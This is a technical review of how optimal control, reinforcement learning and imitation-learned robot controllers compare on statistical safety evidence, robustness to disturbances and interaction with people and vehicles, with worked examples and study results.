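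4. Predict that the next run's score will not exceed this threshold. The prediction is right with probability at least 1 − δ.

With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001, the rank is 0.999 × 1,001, which rounds up to 1,000, so the threshold is the worst of the 1,000 scores. In each of three test cases, all 1,000 runs scored zero, so the threshold was zero. Xu and colleagues therefore state with 99.9 per cent confidence that a future run will be safe and reach the target.

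The proof assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new run is then as likely as any other to be the worst of the 1,001, so the probability that it is worse than all the others is at most 1/1,001, just under 0.1 per cent. Runs are exchangeable if they are independent and come from one fixed distribution, but not if the robot's gears wear out, because later runs then tend to be worse.

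The 99.9 per cent is an average over all possible test results, including those with a failure, which would have raised the threshold above zero. It does not bound the failure rate of a particular controller after a clean test. A controller that fails in 0.2 per cent of runs, twice the 0.1 per cent limit the figure appears to set, still has a 13.5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without failure. After 1,000 clean runs, the zero-failure rule bounds the failure rate below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is looser but more relevant to someone deciding whether to use a particular controller.

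The disturbances in these simulations were up to three times as large as the controller was designed to handle, which makes the clean record more impressive. However, they were random and independent at every step, so neither calculation covers a steady side wind, which pushes the same way each time.

Engineers also use conformal thresholds in runtime failure detectors. Many imitation policies output overlapping series of commands, and large disagreements between one series and the next can indicate a problem. Sentinel (Agia and colleagues, 2024) measures this disagreement. With 99 successful runs, an engineer can record the largest disagreement in each, sort the values from smallest to largest, and set the alarm at the 95th. A new successful run will then cause a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time. But the successful runs give no bound on how many failures the detector misses. A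 policy's commands may stay consistent while the robot reaches smoothly for the wrong cup, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

The zero-failure rule requires very long trials when failures must be rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied it to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by this rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Aviation rules use a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for which the same calculation gives three billion failure-free hours.

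Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and according to its published analyses they have about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. We can assume, for round numbers, that such a record covers 270 million miles, close to RAND's figure.

Suppose Waymo's cars had 200 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000. This would be strong evidence of a reduction, because injury crashes are common enough to count. Chance variation in the 200 is about 28 either way, which puts the reduction between 77 and 83 per cent. The human benchmark is probably a larger source of error, since it depends on matching the roads and estimating how many minor crashes people never report.

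The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the rate RAND used, human driving would lead to about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would barely give 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo's cars have also been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Blaming Waymo would be unfair, but excluding the crash requires a judgement about fault, whereas the human rate counts deaths regardless of fault.

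Waymo's record also reflects a whole system, of which the learned policy is only one part. Waymo says that neural networks interpret the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car, and that a separate onboard layer checks the path. The company also chooses where the cars drive and has staff who can advise them remotely. The record is therefore not evidence that a network would perform as well without the checks.

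An average over all miles is also weak evidence about rare conditions. If a certain kind of roadworks accounts for one mile in 10,000, the fleet has driven only 27,000 miles through it. Even with no injury crash there, the zero-failure rule would only put the injury-crash rate below one per 9,000 miles, and that limit is about 30 times the human average in the example above. Crash statistics also leave out errors that don't cause a crash. If several cars drove into a construction closure and stopped without hitting anything, none of them would appear in the figures.

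A record this long also spans years of software updates, and strictly speaking each new version starts its record from zero. Engineers can replay old situations in simulation and argue that little has changed, but that argument depends on the simulator and on their choice of situations. Snyder and colleagues' two towel-folding policies differed by 36 percentage points in success, even though they came from the same training run. A faulty update can also reach every car in the fleet at once, so the resulting crashes would violate the zero-failure rule's assumption of independence.

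## How do the two cope with noise and disturbances nobody modelled?

Engineers can test rare disturbances without waiting for them to appear in a fleet's records. They can push a robot, put it on a slippery floor or weaken its motors, then repeat the test with a different controller. Most published comparisons of this kind test optimal control against RL policies, and they are poor evidence about imitation policies. This is because an RL policy can learn from thousands of falls in simulation, while an imitation policy learns from expert demonstrations that seldom show the robot in difficulty.

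### Drone racing and the choice of objective

One of the best-known comparisons is *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* (Song et al., 2023), which tested an RL policy against two optimal controllers on drones racing through a series of gates. One controller was an MPC that tracked a precomputed time-optimal trajectory. The other used contouring control, which follows a fixed path but chooses the speed along it. The RL policy had no trajectory or path to follow, only a reward for progress towards the next gate.

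In one drone study, reinforcement learning outperformed optimal control across 50 simulated trials of each method in a nominal simulator and in a more realistic one that models the airflow around the propeller blades. On a real high-performance drone, the learned policy reached 108 kilometres per hour and accelerations of more than 12 times gravity. After minutes of training on a standard workstation, it flew faster than three professional pilots.

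RL could have won because it is a better optimiser or because it had a better objective. To separate these explanations, Song and colleagues also trained an RL policy to track the same time-optimal trajectory as the MPC, and compared it with the policy trained for gate progress. They concluded that RL won because it could optimise gate progress directly, not because it is a better optimiser.

Tracking is a poor goal once something unexpected happens. Suppose a gust moves the drone half a metre off its line, but the drone will still fit through the gate. The tracker uses thrust to return to the line, although flying straight on would be faster. A time-optimal trajectory also needs nearly all the available thrust, so the tracker has little left for corrections. Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control*, make the same criticism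 of spacecraft that follow a plan uploaded from the ground. They cite the principle, from research on human movement, of correcting a deviation only if it interferes with the task.

This explanation is more convincing than the lap times alone because the comparison between two RL policies does not depend on how well anyone tuned the MPC. But it is an argument against splitting a task into a plan and a tracker, which an MPC does not have to do. Contouring control already avoids part of this split, though it still has to stay near a path chosen in advance. Izzo and colleagues accept that RL may define a better objective, but only for systems where uncertainty dominates and optimal control performs too poorly. Engineers measure a spacecraft's mass and thrusters thoroughly before launch, and several RL studies in that field report how far their policies fall short of the optimum.

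### Training on many slightly different robots

Song and colleagues also credit domain randomisation for the policy's robustness. For each run, the training program draws the simulated robot's mass, friction or motor strength at random from a chosen range. A single policy has to do well on all the resulting robots, so it cannot rely on the exact properties of any one.

Suppose the tipping body's penalty at each step is x², with no penalty or limit on corrections, and the motors deliver m times the commanded input. If training uses only m = 1, the best rule is u = −1.2x, which brings the body upright in one step. If the motors are twice as strong (m = 2), the same rule gives x(k+1) = −1.2x(k), and the body falls.

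If the program now draws m at random between 0.5 and 2, the linear rule with the lowest average cost is about u = −0.9x. The loop factor is then 0.75 for the weakest motors and −0.6 for the strongest, so the body recovers in every case. This rule is more robust, but its total cost at m = 1 is about 10 per cent higher than before.

A robust control designer who wanted the fastest recovery in the worst case would choose nearly the same rule, u = −0.96x. The main difference is that the robust design comes with a proof for every m in the range. Randomised training minimises an average over samples, so the resulting network may still fail for some combination of values that the program rarely drew.

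Randomisation also protects only against changes in the quantities varied during training. The training covered a fourfold range of motor strength, but no delays. If commands reach the tipping body two steps late, the rule −0.9x makes it swing further each time until it falls.

### Pushes, floors and weak motors

*Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (Mandralis, Murray and Gharib, 2025) tests an RL policy and MPC on a real 5.5-kilogram quadrotor that tilts its rotors in mid-air and lands on them, using them as wheels. Beyond a tilt of 60 degrees, full thrust can no longer hold the robot up. The RL policy was trained with randomised thrust and pushes, but it transferred to the robot only after the simulator also included a 20-millisecond observation delay and the time the motors take to change speed. The MPC landed the robot without a model of either effect.

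In the landings the researchers report in detail, the RL policy touched down at 0.5 metres per second with a tilt of 65 degrees, compared with 1.0 metre per second and 60 degrees for the MPC. The RL policy also rocked more from side to side on the way down, which the researchers attribute to errors in the simulated delay and motor response. The MPC's heading drifted instead.

They then simulated 64 pushes for each controller, varying the direction and the force, up to twice the robot's total thrust. The RL policy recovered almost completely from forces of up to about 1.25 to 1.5 times the total thrust, far stronger than the pushes in its training, but failed above that. The MPC never recovered as well over any similar range, and the robot often hit the ground too hard, but it handled the largest pushes better than the RL policy did.

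When the rotors were damaged unequally, the MPC failed in almost every test, while the RL policy still recovered from considerable pushes. Three rotors lost 10 to 20 per cent of their thrust and the fourth gained 10 per cent. Each change was within the training range, but all four rotors had changed together in training, so this combination was new to the policy.

The MPC had taken extensive engineering work and could already land the robot, but its model left out the motor lag and delay that the simulator included and the RL policy had trained with. Mandralis and colleagues plan to test an MPC that accounts for both, and they expect that one that estimates rotor damage would do much better. Their results therefore compare the RL policy with an MPC that had less information.

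The gap looks larger in Schperberg, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), *MOBIUS*, which introduces a 10-kilogram robot that can walk, crawl, roll and climb. They applied sudden velocity changes to the standing robot, each lasting a tenth of a second, and increased them until it fell. The model-based controller failed at about 0.05 metres per second and the RL policy at more than 0.25. They don't state how many trials they ran.

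The simplified model behind the tipping body suggests that 0.05 metres per second is a small push. A sudden change of velocity shifts x by the change divided by ω. With this robot's centre of mass 35 centimetres up, ω is about 5.3 per second, so the smaller push shifts x by 0.9 centimetres and the larger one by 4.7. A robot that can move the pressure under its feet by a little over a centimetre in the direction of the push should withstand the smaller one without stepping.

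The baseline was fairly simple. It chose footsteps with a standard formula and moved the feet along fixed sine curves, while an MPC calculated the ground forces. Because the motors accept only position commands, another controller had to convert these forces into movements. The robot's heavy forearms also made it hard to model. The RL policy had trained with random kicks. The fivefold difference is good evidence that RL was more practical for this robot, but weak evidence about what model-based control can achieve. In crawling, where balance is easier, the two performed about equally well.

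*Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation*, by Tanaka, Zhu and colleagues (2025), compares how an RL policy and an MPC coped with different ground surfaces as a child-sized humanoid stepped on the spot. The RL policy worked on synthetic grass, foam and smooth concrete, although the robot's feet sometimes bounced too much on hard floors. The MPC kept the robot stepping on grass for 15 minutes but was unreliable on foam and concrete, despite attempts to tune it. Two of the researchers also worked on MOBIUS, so the studies are not fully independent.

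The MPC was faster, with a reported top speed of 0.25 metres per second against 0.18 for the RL policy. But it was built around a fixed sequence of steps, so it struggled when someone pushed the robot while it stood still. The RL policy could stand, take two steps after a forward pull of 0.38 metres per second, and stand again. That pull was within the range of its training kicks, 0.2 to 0.45 metres per second. The number of trials is again not stated.

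Tuning can change an MPC's results even when the model and constraints stay the same. In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026) compared a hand-tuned MPC with the same controller after a program had used recorded runs to adjust its cost weights and force model. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid received three sideways pushes and a twist as it walked. Over six trials, the adjustments cut the average settling time from 0.053 to 0.037 seconds and the peak error after a push by about 5 per cent. Most of the learned change was a heavier penalty on the final state of each plan, which makes up for a short planning horizon.

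These gains are modest, but the hand-tuned version is also informative. Each sideways push was 18 newtons for a tenth of a second. On a robot of about 35 kilograms, that changes the velocity by roughly 0.05 metres per second, as much as the push that made the baseline fail on MOBIUS. The G1 is taller and easier to model, so the tests are not equivalent. Still, they suggest that readers should check how strong the baseline is before crediting RL with the whole difference.

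### A policy that departs from its teacher

The Digit experiments come closest to isolating what each part of training adds. Digit is a full-size humanoid, and its model-based controller uses a constant-height model much like the one used for the tipping body. In *PreCi*, Jung, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to copy this controller with DAgger and then improved the network with RL. *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Gu, 2026) reports further tests. Copying took about 5.5 hours on one graphics processor, and RL took another 31.5.

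RL tends to spoil the gait that the network has copied. In the training simulator, the policy learned to swing its feet inwards, which improved its reward but made it more likely to trip on the real robot. A penalty for differing from the teacher prevents this, but it also makes the policy follow the teacher where the teacher is wrong. Jung and colleagues therefore vary the penalty with the body's vertical speed v, which the teacher's model assumes to be zero. In Gu's version, the weight is

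5 · exp(−v²/0.0159)

The weight is 5 when the body moves level, 2.7 at a vertical speed of 0.1 metres per second and 0.02 at 0.3, so the policy stays close to its teacher on flat ground but is largely free to walk differently on a slope.

Gu tested five controllers on ramps in a simulator and on a real board covered with poppy seeds or olive oil. The simulator came from the robot's manufacturer, and none of the policies had been trained in it.

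| Controller | Reached top of 10° ramp | Reached top of 14° ramp | Speed error on 14° ramp | Crossed slippery board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based teacher | 0% | 0% | 34.4% | 0% |
| RL alone | 85% | 0% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Copying, then RL | 100% | 100% | 30.7% | 40% |
| The same, with a constant penalty | 100% | 100% | 28.7% | 0% |
| The same, with the varying penalty | 100% | 100% | 18.9% | 100% |

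The policy trained by RL alone did badly even though it had reached the end of the course in its own simulator, which suggests that it had overfitted to that simulator. Trial and error therefore does not produce robustness by itself. The varying penalty also gave the highest walking speed on the real robot, 1.5 metres per second against about 0.5 for the teacher.

The 100 per cent on the slippery board means five successes in five trials. By the calculation for records without failures, this supports a success rate of at least 55 per cent. The policy's lead over the teacher is too large to be luck, but its lead over the policy that crossed in 40 per cent of trials could be. The varying penalty may not explain this success, because a foot can slip while the body stays level. Gu acknowledges this limitation and suggests adding a measure of how fast the planted foot slides.

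The teacher was a weak baseline on these surfaces because its model assumes flat ground and no slipping. Gu's thesis also develops an MPC that plans recovery from a push within two steps, but it is for a different robot, and the Digit tests did not include it. Those tests show that a learned policy can outperform a particular model-based controller while keeping the useful parts of its gait, but they don't show whether it would outperform the best one available.

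### Copying optimal control in space

After its initial training, Digit's policy learned mostly by RL. Researchers at the European Space Agency (ESA) have tested networks trained only by imitating optimal control. These guidance and control networks map a spacecraft's state directly to thruster commands. As with approximate MPC, the aim is to avoid solving an optimisation problem on board, where computers are slow and solvers sometimes fail.

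Training examples usually come from solving an optimal control problem from each of many starting states, which has typically limited datasets to tens of thousands of trajectories. Izzo and colleagues describe a faster method, backward generation of optimal examples, which starts at the end of an optimal trajectory and works backwards. It uses Pontryagin's conditions, equations that link an optimal command to how the remaining cost changes with the state.

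For the tipping body under LQR, the remaining cost is 1.952x², and the optimal command equals −1.952 times the next lean. If the next lean is 0.01 cm, the command before it must have been −0.0195 cm, and the lean before that command was (0.01 + 0.0195)/1.2 = 0.0246 cm. This earlier lean and its command form an exact training pair, found without any search. After five backward steps the lean is 0.9 cm, and every pair is optimal. On harder problems, the method has produced public datasets of millions of trajectories, but it works only where Pontryagin's equations can be solved in this way.

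Without such large datasets, many of these networks have become unstable in use, because their errors compounded and carried the spacecraft out of the region the examples cover. Strong disturbances can cause this even with a large dataset. DAgger helps, but each round requires more solutions from the slow solver.

Optimal commands are also hard to copy because they can change abruptly. The fastest way to move a spacecraft from one point to another is often full thrust forwards and then full thrust backwards. A smooth network replaces this sudden switch with a gradual change, so the spacecraft brakes slightly too early or too late.

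The ESA team use quadcopters as a test bed because, like spacecraft, they have little computing power, and they face larger modelling errors than most spacecraft. In a simulated flight in *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (Izzo, Meoni and colleagues, 2022), the network's commands closely matched the optimal ones, and the quadcopter stayed stable after the manoeuvre ended at about 2.1 seconds. In 2023, Ferede and colleagues, several of whom also work on the spacecraft networks, found that unmodelled turning forces caused much of the mismatch between simulation and real flight. They computed optimal trajectories for a quadcopter under various constant turning forces, trained a network on them, and had the quadcopter estimate the actual force in flight and pass it to the network.

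This is domain randomisation, except that the network also receives an estimate of what has changed. It made real flights more robust, but only against the type of disturbance the researchers had identified. An autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology later used a network of this family to beat champion human pilots at a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi. Its designers trained that network by RL, so the win is not evidence for imitation.

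Researchers have also begun to analyse these networks mathematically. One study calculated how much delay a quadcopter controlled by such a network could tolerate, and found that this depended on the network's architecture. *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (Origer, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) approximates the final state of a mission as a polynomial in the errors of its initial state. An engineer can use this polynomial to calculate how a range of starting errors spreads by landing, without simulating thousands of cases. The results cover uncertainty about where the spacecraft starts, but not forces missing from the model.

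### When the camera moves

An imitation policy that works from images can fail when the camera moves, even if nothing disturbs the robot. Suppose a camera one metre above a table turns by 5 degrees. Everything in the image shifts by the equivalent of about 9 centimetres on the table, which is more than the width of a cup. If all the demonstrations used one camera position, the policy may have learned to reach for a place in the image, and it will then close its hand beside the cup. A model-based controller that locates the cup with the same camera would also miss, but its designer could fix this by updating the camera calibration. The policy has no separate calibration to update, because information about the camera is spread across its weights.

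Two benchmarks from October 2025 measured this kind of sensitivity in vision-language-action models. Both build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. LIBERO-Plus varies seven things, including the camera position, the lighting, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes to the camera position or the robot's starting pose cut success from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent.

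Changing the wording had surprisingly little effect. Further tests showed that the models largely ignored the instruction rather than understanding the new sentences. In the original benchmark, the scene usually reveals the task, so a policy can fit the demonstrations without using the words. The policy that brakes when it sees the dashboard light makes the same kind of mistake.

LIBERO-PRO found an even larger drop when it changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Models that had scored above 90 per cent fell to zero. Some still made grasping movements after an irrelevant object replaced the target, which suggests that they had memorised movements for familiar scenes.

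These results are for models from 2025, and later ones may be less brittle. The models had also been trained further on the narrow LIBERO tasks, which encourages memorisation. In the Toyota study, policies with broad training held up better than single-task ones when the lighting, textures and camera positions changed. More varied demonstrations therefore seem to help, as randomised simulators help RL. But varying demonstrations takes far more work, because a person has to move the camera by hand, while a simulator can change friction thousands of times a second.

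### Searching for the worst disturbance

All these tests use disturbances that somebody selected or drew at random, and neither method reliably finds the most harmful ones. For the tipping body under u = −0.7x, random disturbances of up to 0.1 cm produce a typical lean of 0.07 cm. The lean approaches 0.2 cm, about three times as much, if the disturbances always push the same way at full strength.

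The worst pattern of pushes also depends on the controller. Under u = −1.7x, the loop factor is −0.5, so the body overshoots at every step. A steady push then moves it by only 0.07 cm, but a push that reverses at every step can move it by 0.2 cm. Testing both controllers with only a steady push would make the second look three times as good, although their worst cases are equal.

An engineer can directly calculate the worst pattern of disturbances for a linear loop, but a program has to search for it when a neural network controls a legged robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi and colleagues searched for sequences of small disturbances that would make four-legged robots with RL policies fail. They found such sequences even for policies that had seemed very robust in ordinary tests. They confirmed the weaknesses on a real robot and used the sequences to train a better policy.

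Such sequences may be very unlikely in practice, because wind and uneven ground are not chosen to make the robot fall. For a delivery robot, a failure that needs 20 precisely timed nudges matters less than one that needs a single wet tile. The search is more useful for finding unsuspected weaknesses than for estimating how often the robot will fall. The policy may still have weaknesses even if the search finds none.

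### Choosing by type of disturbance

Robust MPC is the strongest option for pushes of known maximum size on a robot with a good model, because it comes with a proof that none of these experiments gives reason to doubt. The RL policies that recovered well from pushes had all been trained with pushes, and the RL policy on the quadrotor failed abruptly beyond a certain force.

For slopes, soft floors and slippery ground, the evidence favours RL with varied training. The model-based controllers in these tests did worse mainly because their models left out the relevant physics, and nobody has an accurate, fast model of a foot on poppy seeds. A better model-based controller might narrow the gap. RL alone failed on Digit, which shows that how a controller is trained matters as much as the choice of method.

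Delays and slow motors can make either approach fail. The quadrotor's MPC tolerated them even though its model left them out, but related LQG controllers can have almost no stability margin, so an engineer has to check each design. An RL policy needs these effects in its training simulator, where they are easy to add once somebody has measured them.

Imitation policies have the least evidence of robustness. The RL results do not apply to them, and benchmarks with moved cameras show large drops in performance from changes that a person would hardly notice. An engineer who expects such changes should include them in the demonstrations and test each one separately.

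## What happens when other people, vehicles or robots react?

People, drivers and other robots change their behaviour in response to what a robot does, unlike a slippery floor. Most of the guarantees so far assume that the disturbance w keeps the same bound or distribution when the controller changes, and these reactions undermine that assumption.

### A merge that depends on who commits

Suppose a robot car needs a 15-metre gap to merge in front of another car, but the gap is only 10 metres. If the robot stays in the middle of its lane, the other driver keeps the same speed and the gap stays at 10 metres. If the robot signals and moves to the edge of its lane, the driver slows by 2 metres per second, and after four seconds the gap is 18 metres.

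Suppose an engineer records 1,000 approaches by a robot that waits for a 15-metre gap before merging, and no gap ever opens. By the zero-failure rule, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a gap opens in fewer than 0.3 per cent of approaches. This estimate is correct for the waiting robot but badly wrong for one that commits to merging. A planner that relies on it will wait until the lane runs out, so the engineer will never collect the data that would correct it.

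The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the engineer records a robot that commits early, and drivers make room in 990 of 1,000 merges. Someone then counts on the 18-metre gap and changes the policy so that the robot stays in the middle of its lane until the last second and crosses quickly. The drivers now get no warning, so the gap stays at 10 metres.

Simulated trials have the same weakness. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a simulator can predict one policy's accident rate correctly and get the next policy's wrong. The new policy may occasionally do something that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their confusion.

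### The freezing robot

The simplest way to plan among people is to predict where each will go and avoid those places. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide, each centred 1 metre from a wall. Each is half a metre wide, which leaves 1.5 metres between them for a robot 0.6 metres wide. But if the predictions can be wrong by 0.2 metres sideways for every second ahead, and the robot will meet the people in three seconds, only 0.3 metres of that gap is sure to be clear. The spaces beside the walls are even narrower, so the robot stops.

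Trautman and Krause (2010) argued that better predictions would not solve this freezing-robot problem. If four people walk abreast in the same corridor, the gaps between them are about 0.4 metres, so even a perfect forecast of their present paths leaves the robot no route, although in reality they would move aside. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that the planner needs a model of how people and the robot jointly avoid collisions.

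Freezing still happens with modern methods. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested an MPC that widens its safety margins whenever its forecasts of pedestrians turn out wrong. In a simulated crowd of eight people walking towards the robot, the MPC never reached its goal within the time limit. A planner that reacted only to people's current positions collided in every run.

Their own controller treats the margins as a penalty while it plans, then checks the finished plan against them. If the plan fails, the controller looks for a safe alternative, such as slowing down, and brakes if it finds none. It reached the goal in at least 80 per cent of runs in every setting. It collided in at most 10 per cent of runs in the main comparison, but in 20 per cent in a separate test in one of the same settings. Each setting had only ten runs, so such differences mean little.

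The guarantee is weaker than it may sound:

share of steps too close to someone ≤ δ + r + share of steps with a missed pedestrian or no plan that passes the check

Here δ is the chosen error rate, and r shrinks slowly as the robot takes more steps, only about halving between a thousand steps and a million. The last term is likely to be largest in a dense crowd, where the guarantee matters most. The bound also applies to a long-run average, so it gives little assurance to the person currently in front of the robot.

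### Worst cases and games

A worst-case planner allows for anything the other agent can physically do, whatever that agent wants. In the merge, the driver could accelerate and close the gap, so the robot waits for a gap that would still be large enough if the driver did. Robust MPC and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability both work this way if the disturbance bound covers every possible reaction. The guarantee then still holds if the policy changes, but the robot may wait for a very long time.

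Game-theoretic planning treats the other agent as having its own goals and choosing its actions with the robot's in mind. Suppose waiting would delay a robot car by five seconds and a human driver by one, and both want above all to avoid a crash. Each does best to go if the other waits and to wait if the other goes. This gives two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The robot goes first in one, and the driver goes first in the other. The cars crash if the robot acts on the first equilibrium and the driver on the second.

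If the driver is looking, a visible commitment by the robot can settle which equilibrium applies. If a crash is weighted the same as a million lost seconds in the robot's cost function, an irrevocable merge is worthwhile only if the driver fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 200,000 cases. Moving to the edge of the lane is much less risky, because the robot can still turn back if the driver doesn't respond.

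*Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such assumptions matter. It simulated a robot crossing a 12-metre square with 20 pedestrians, who either made room for the robot or avoided only each other. The game-theoretic planner, BRNE, looks for a Nash equilibrium between the robot and the crowd. The other planners below are RL policies.

| Planner | Collisions if people make room | Collisions if people ignore the robot | Path length if people make room |
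|---|---|---|---|
| BRNE | 2.4% | 76.0% | 17.8 m |
| RL, trained among people who make room | 0.8% | 40.5% | 10.7 m |
| RL, trained among people who ignore the robot | 0.0% | 2.8% | 16.2 m |
| RL, trained on a variety of crowds | 0.2% | 7.8% | 13.9 m |
| RL, with an estimate of who is responding | 0.7% | 4.5% | 11.0 m |

The second row shows the merge problem again. The policy is very safe among cooperative people but collides in two out of five runs among uncooperative ones. The third policy avoids this, but when people cooperate, its paths are about 50% longer.

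The last row is Santjoko and colleagues' own method. A network estimates from each pedestrian's recent motion whether they are responding to the robot, and the policy becomes more cautious when nearby pedestrians are not. This seems a better compromise than training on a variety of crowds, though it is slightly less safe than constant caution. The estimates were right about 85 per cent of the time in simulation, where each person either responds or doesn't, and 73 per cent on recordings of real people (averaged over the two types). In the tests on a real robot, the researchers supplied the correct labels instead of using the network's estimates.

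### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Human drivers avoid freezing by assuming that others will behave reasonably. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye turned this assumption into a set of formal rules called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). The best-known rule gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front.

Suppose the rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes at no more than b_max. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It therefore covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_min or harder, so it needs at most another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The front car stops within a distance of at least v_f²/(2b_max). If b_min is smaller than b_max, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped,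 so the safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Let both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 = 79 metres

If the rear car can guarantee braking at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 39 metres. But if the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops in 11 fewer metres, and a rear car that kept exactly 79 metres may hit it. Setting b_max very high would prevent this, but the rear car would then have to stay 135 metres back, as if every vehicle ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

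RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way and poor visibility. It allows lane changes that affect other road users, because a car that never affected anyone when changing lanes would block traffic. The rules apply however the car chooses its actions, so an engineer can use RSS as a safety filter around a learned policy.

The policy guarantees that the car will never cause an accident, but the car can still be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from steering into it. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) states as a theorem that whoever follows the policy will not be held responsible for an accident. This is most useful to a manufacturer or a court. It protects a passenger only while other drivers stay within the assumed limits, although there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules.

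*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof that cars do not collide if they obey the rule for driving in line. The proof covers only the rule, so a real car also needs sensors that detect the vehicle in front and brakes that deliver b_min on a wet road.

### What imitation learns from traffic

Recordings of human driving include many of people's reactions, so an imitation policy can learn from them without anyone modeling the interaction as a game. For example, it can learn that drivers make room for a car that edges over. But the recordings show how people respond to human drivers, so what the policy learned may stop applying once it drives differently from a human.

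Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2019) trained Waymo's ChauffeurNet on about 30 million examples of driving and found that plain behaviour cloning was not enough. They shifted the car's recorded position, as if it had drifted, and trained the network to return it to its route. They also penalised simulated collisions and leaving the road. This training helps with the car's own errors, like the motor noise described earlier. But the other cars in an altered recording still move as they did in the original, so the network does not learn how they would have responded to the drift.

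*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), also from Waymo, adds RL with simple rewards to imitation of more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the data covered, but adding RL reduced failures by more than 38 per cent in the hardest ones.

Results on the nuPlan benchmark show that accuracy at copying human drivers can be a misleading measure of how well a planner drives in traffic. The benchmark's open-loop test checks how well a planner predicts what a human driver did next, while its closed-loop test lets the planner control the car. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that planners trained to forecast human driving did poorly in closed loop, where a rule-based planner did well, and that improving open-loop accuracy could make closed-loop driving worse. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024),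 by nuPlan's developers, reports the same split between open-loop and closed-loop results. In its closed-loop test, the intelligent driver model (IDM), a simple rule for following the car ahead, scored best. The developers warn that this comparison may be unfair because the simulated traffic uses a similar rule.

By 2026 the picture had changed. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, compiles nuPlan scores out of 100 for traffic that replays recordings and traffic that reacts:

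| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Look's best textbook planner | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| CaRL, RL | 91.3 | 90.6 |

The imitation-learned planner now scores close to rule-based planning in replayed traffic, but its score drops by seven points when other cars react. The RL planner's score drops by less than one point, perhaps because it was trained on the consequences of its own actions, although one planner of each kind is weak evidence. An imitation-learned planner corrected by rules scores highest. All these planners are given the true positions of other road users, which a real car does not have.

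Look therefore ran a second comparison in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images. UniAD is a learned driving model with separate parts for perception and planning, and Look replaced only its planner. The best textbook planner raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception. However, a newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, so the result is mostly evidence that UniAD's planner is weak.

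The gains also depended on how the other cars behaved. The textbook planner scored 18 to 19 points higher with standing or oncoming cars, but gained nothing against cars that steered towards it, where both planners scored below 14. The forecasts did not include such a turn, so whether the car escaped depended largely on timing.

### Opponents that behave strangely

Some threats are less obvious than a car steering at the robot. Gleave and colleagues (2020) showed that an opponent can defeat an RL policy without doing anything that looks effective. They used simulated humanoids that had played against copies of themselves to learn games such as blocking a runner or defending a goal. They froze one player's policy and used RL to train an opponent to beat it, with less than 3 per cent as much experience as the frozen policy had been trained on.

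In the blocking game, the new opponent often won by collapsing on the ground in an odd posture, and the runner fell over without being touched. The runner did better when the researchers hid the opponent's position from it, which shows that seeing the strange movements caused the failure. The runner had trained only against sensible opponents, so these movements were outside its training distribution.

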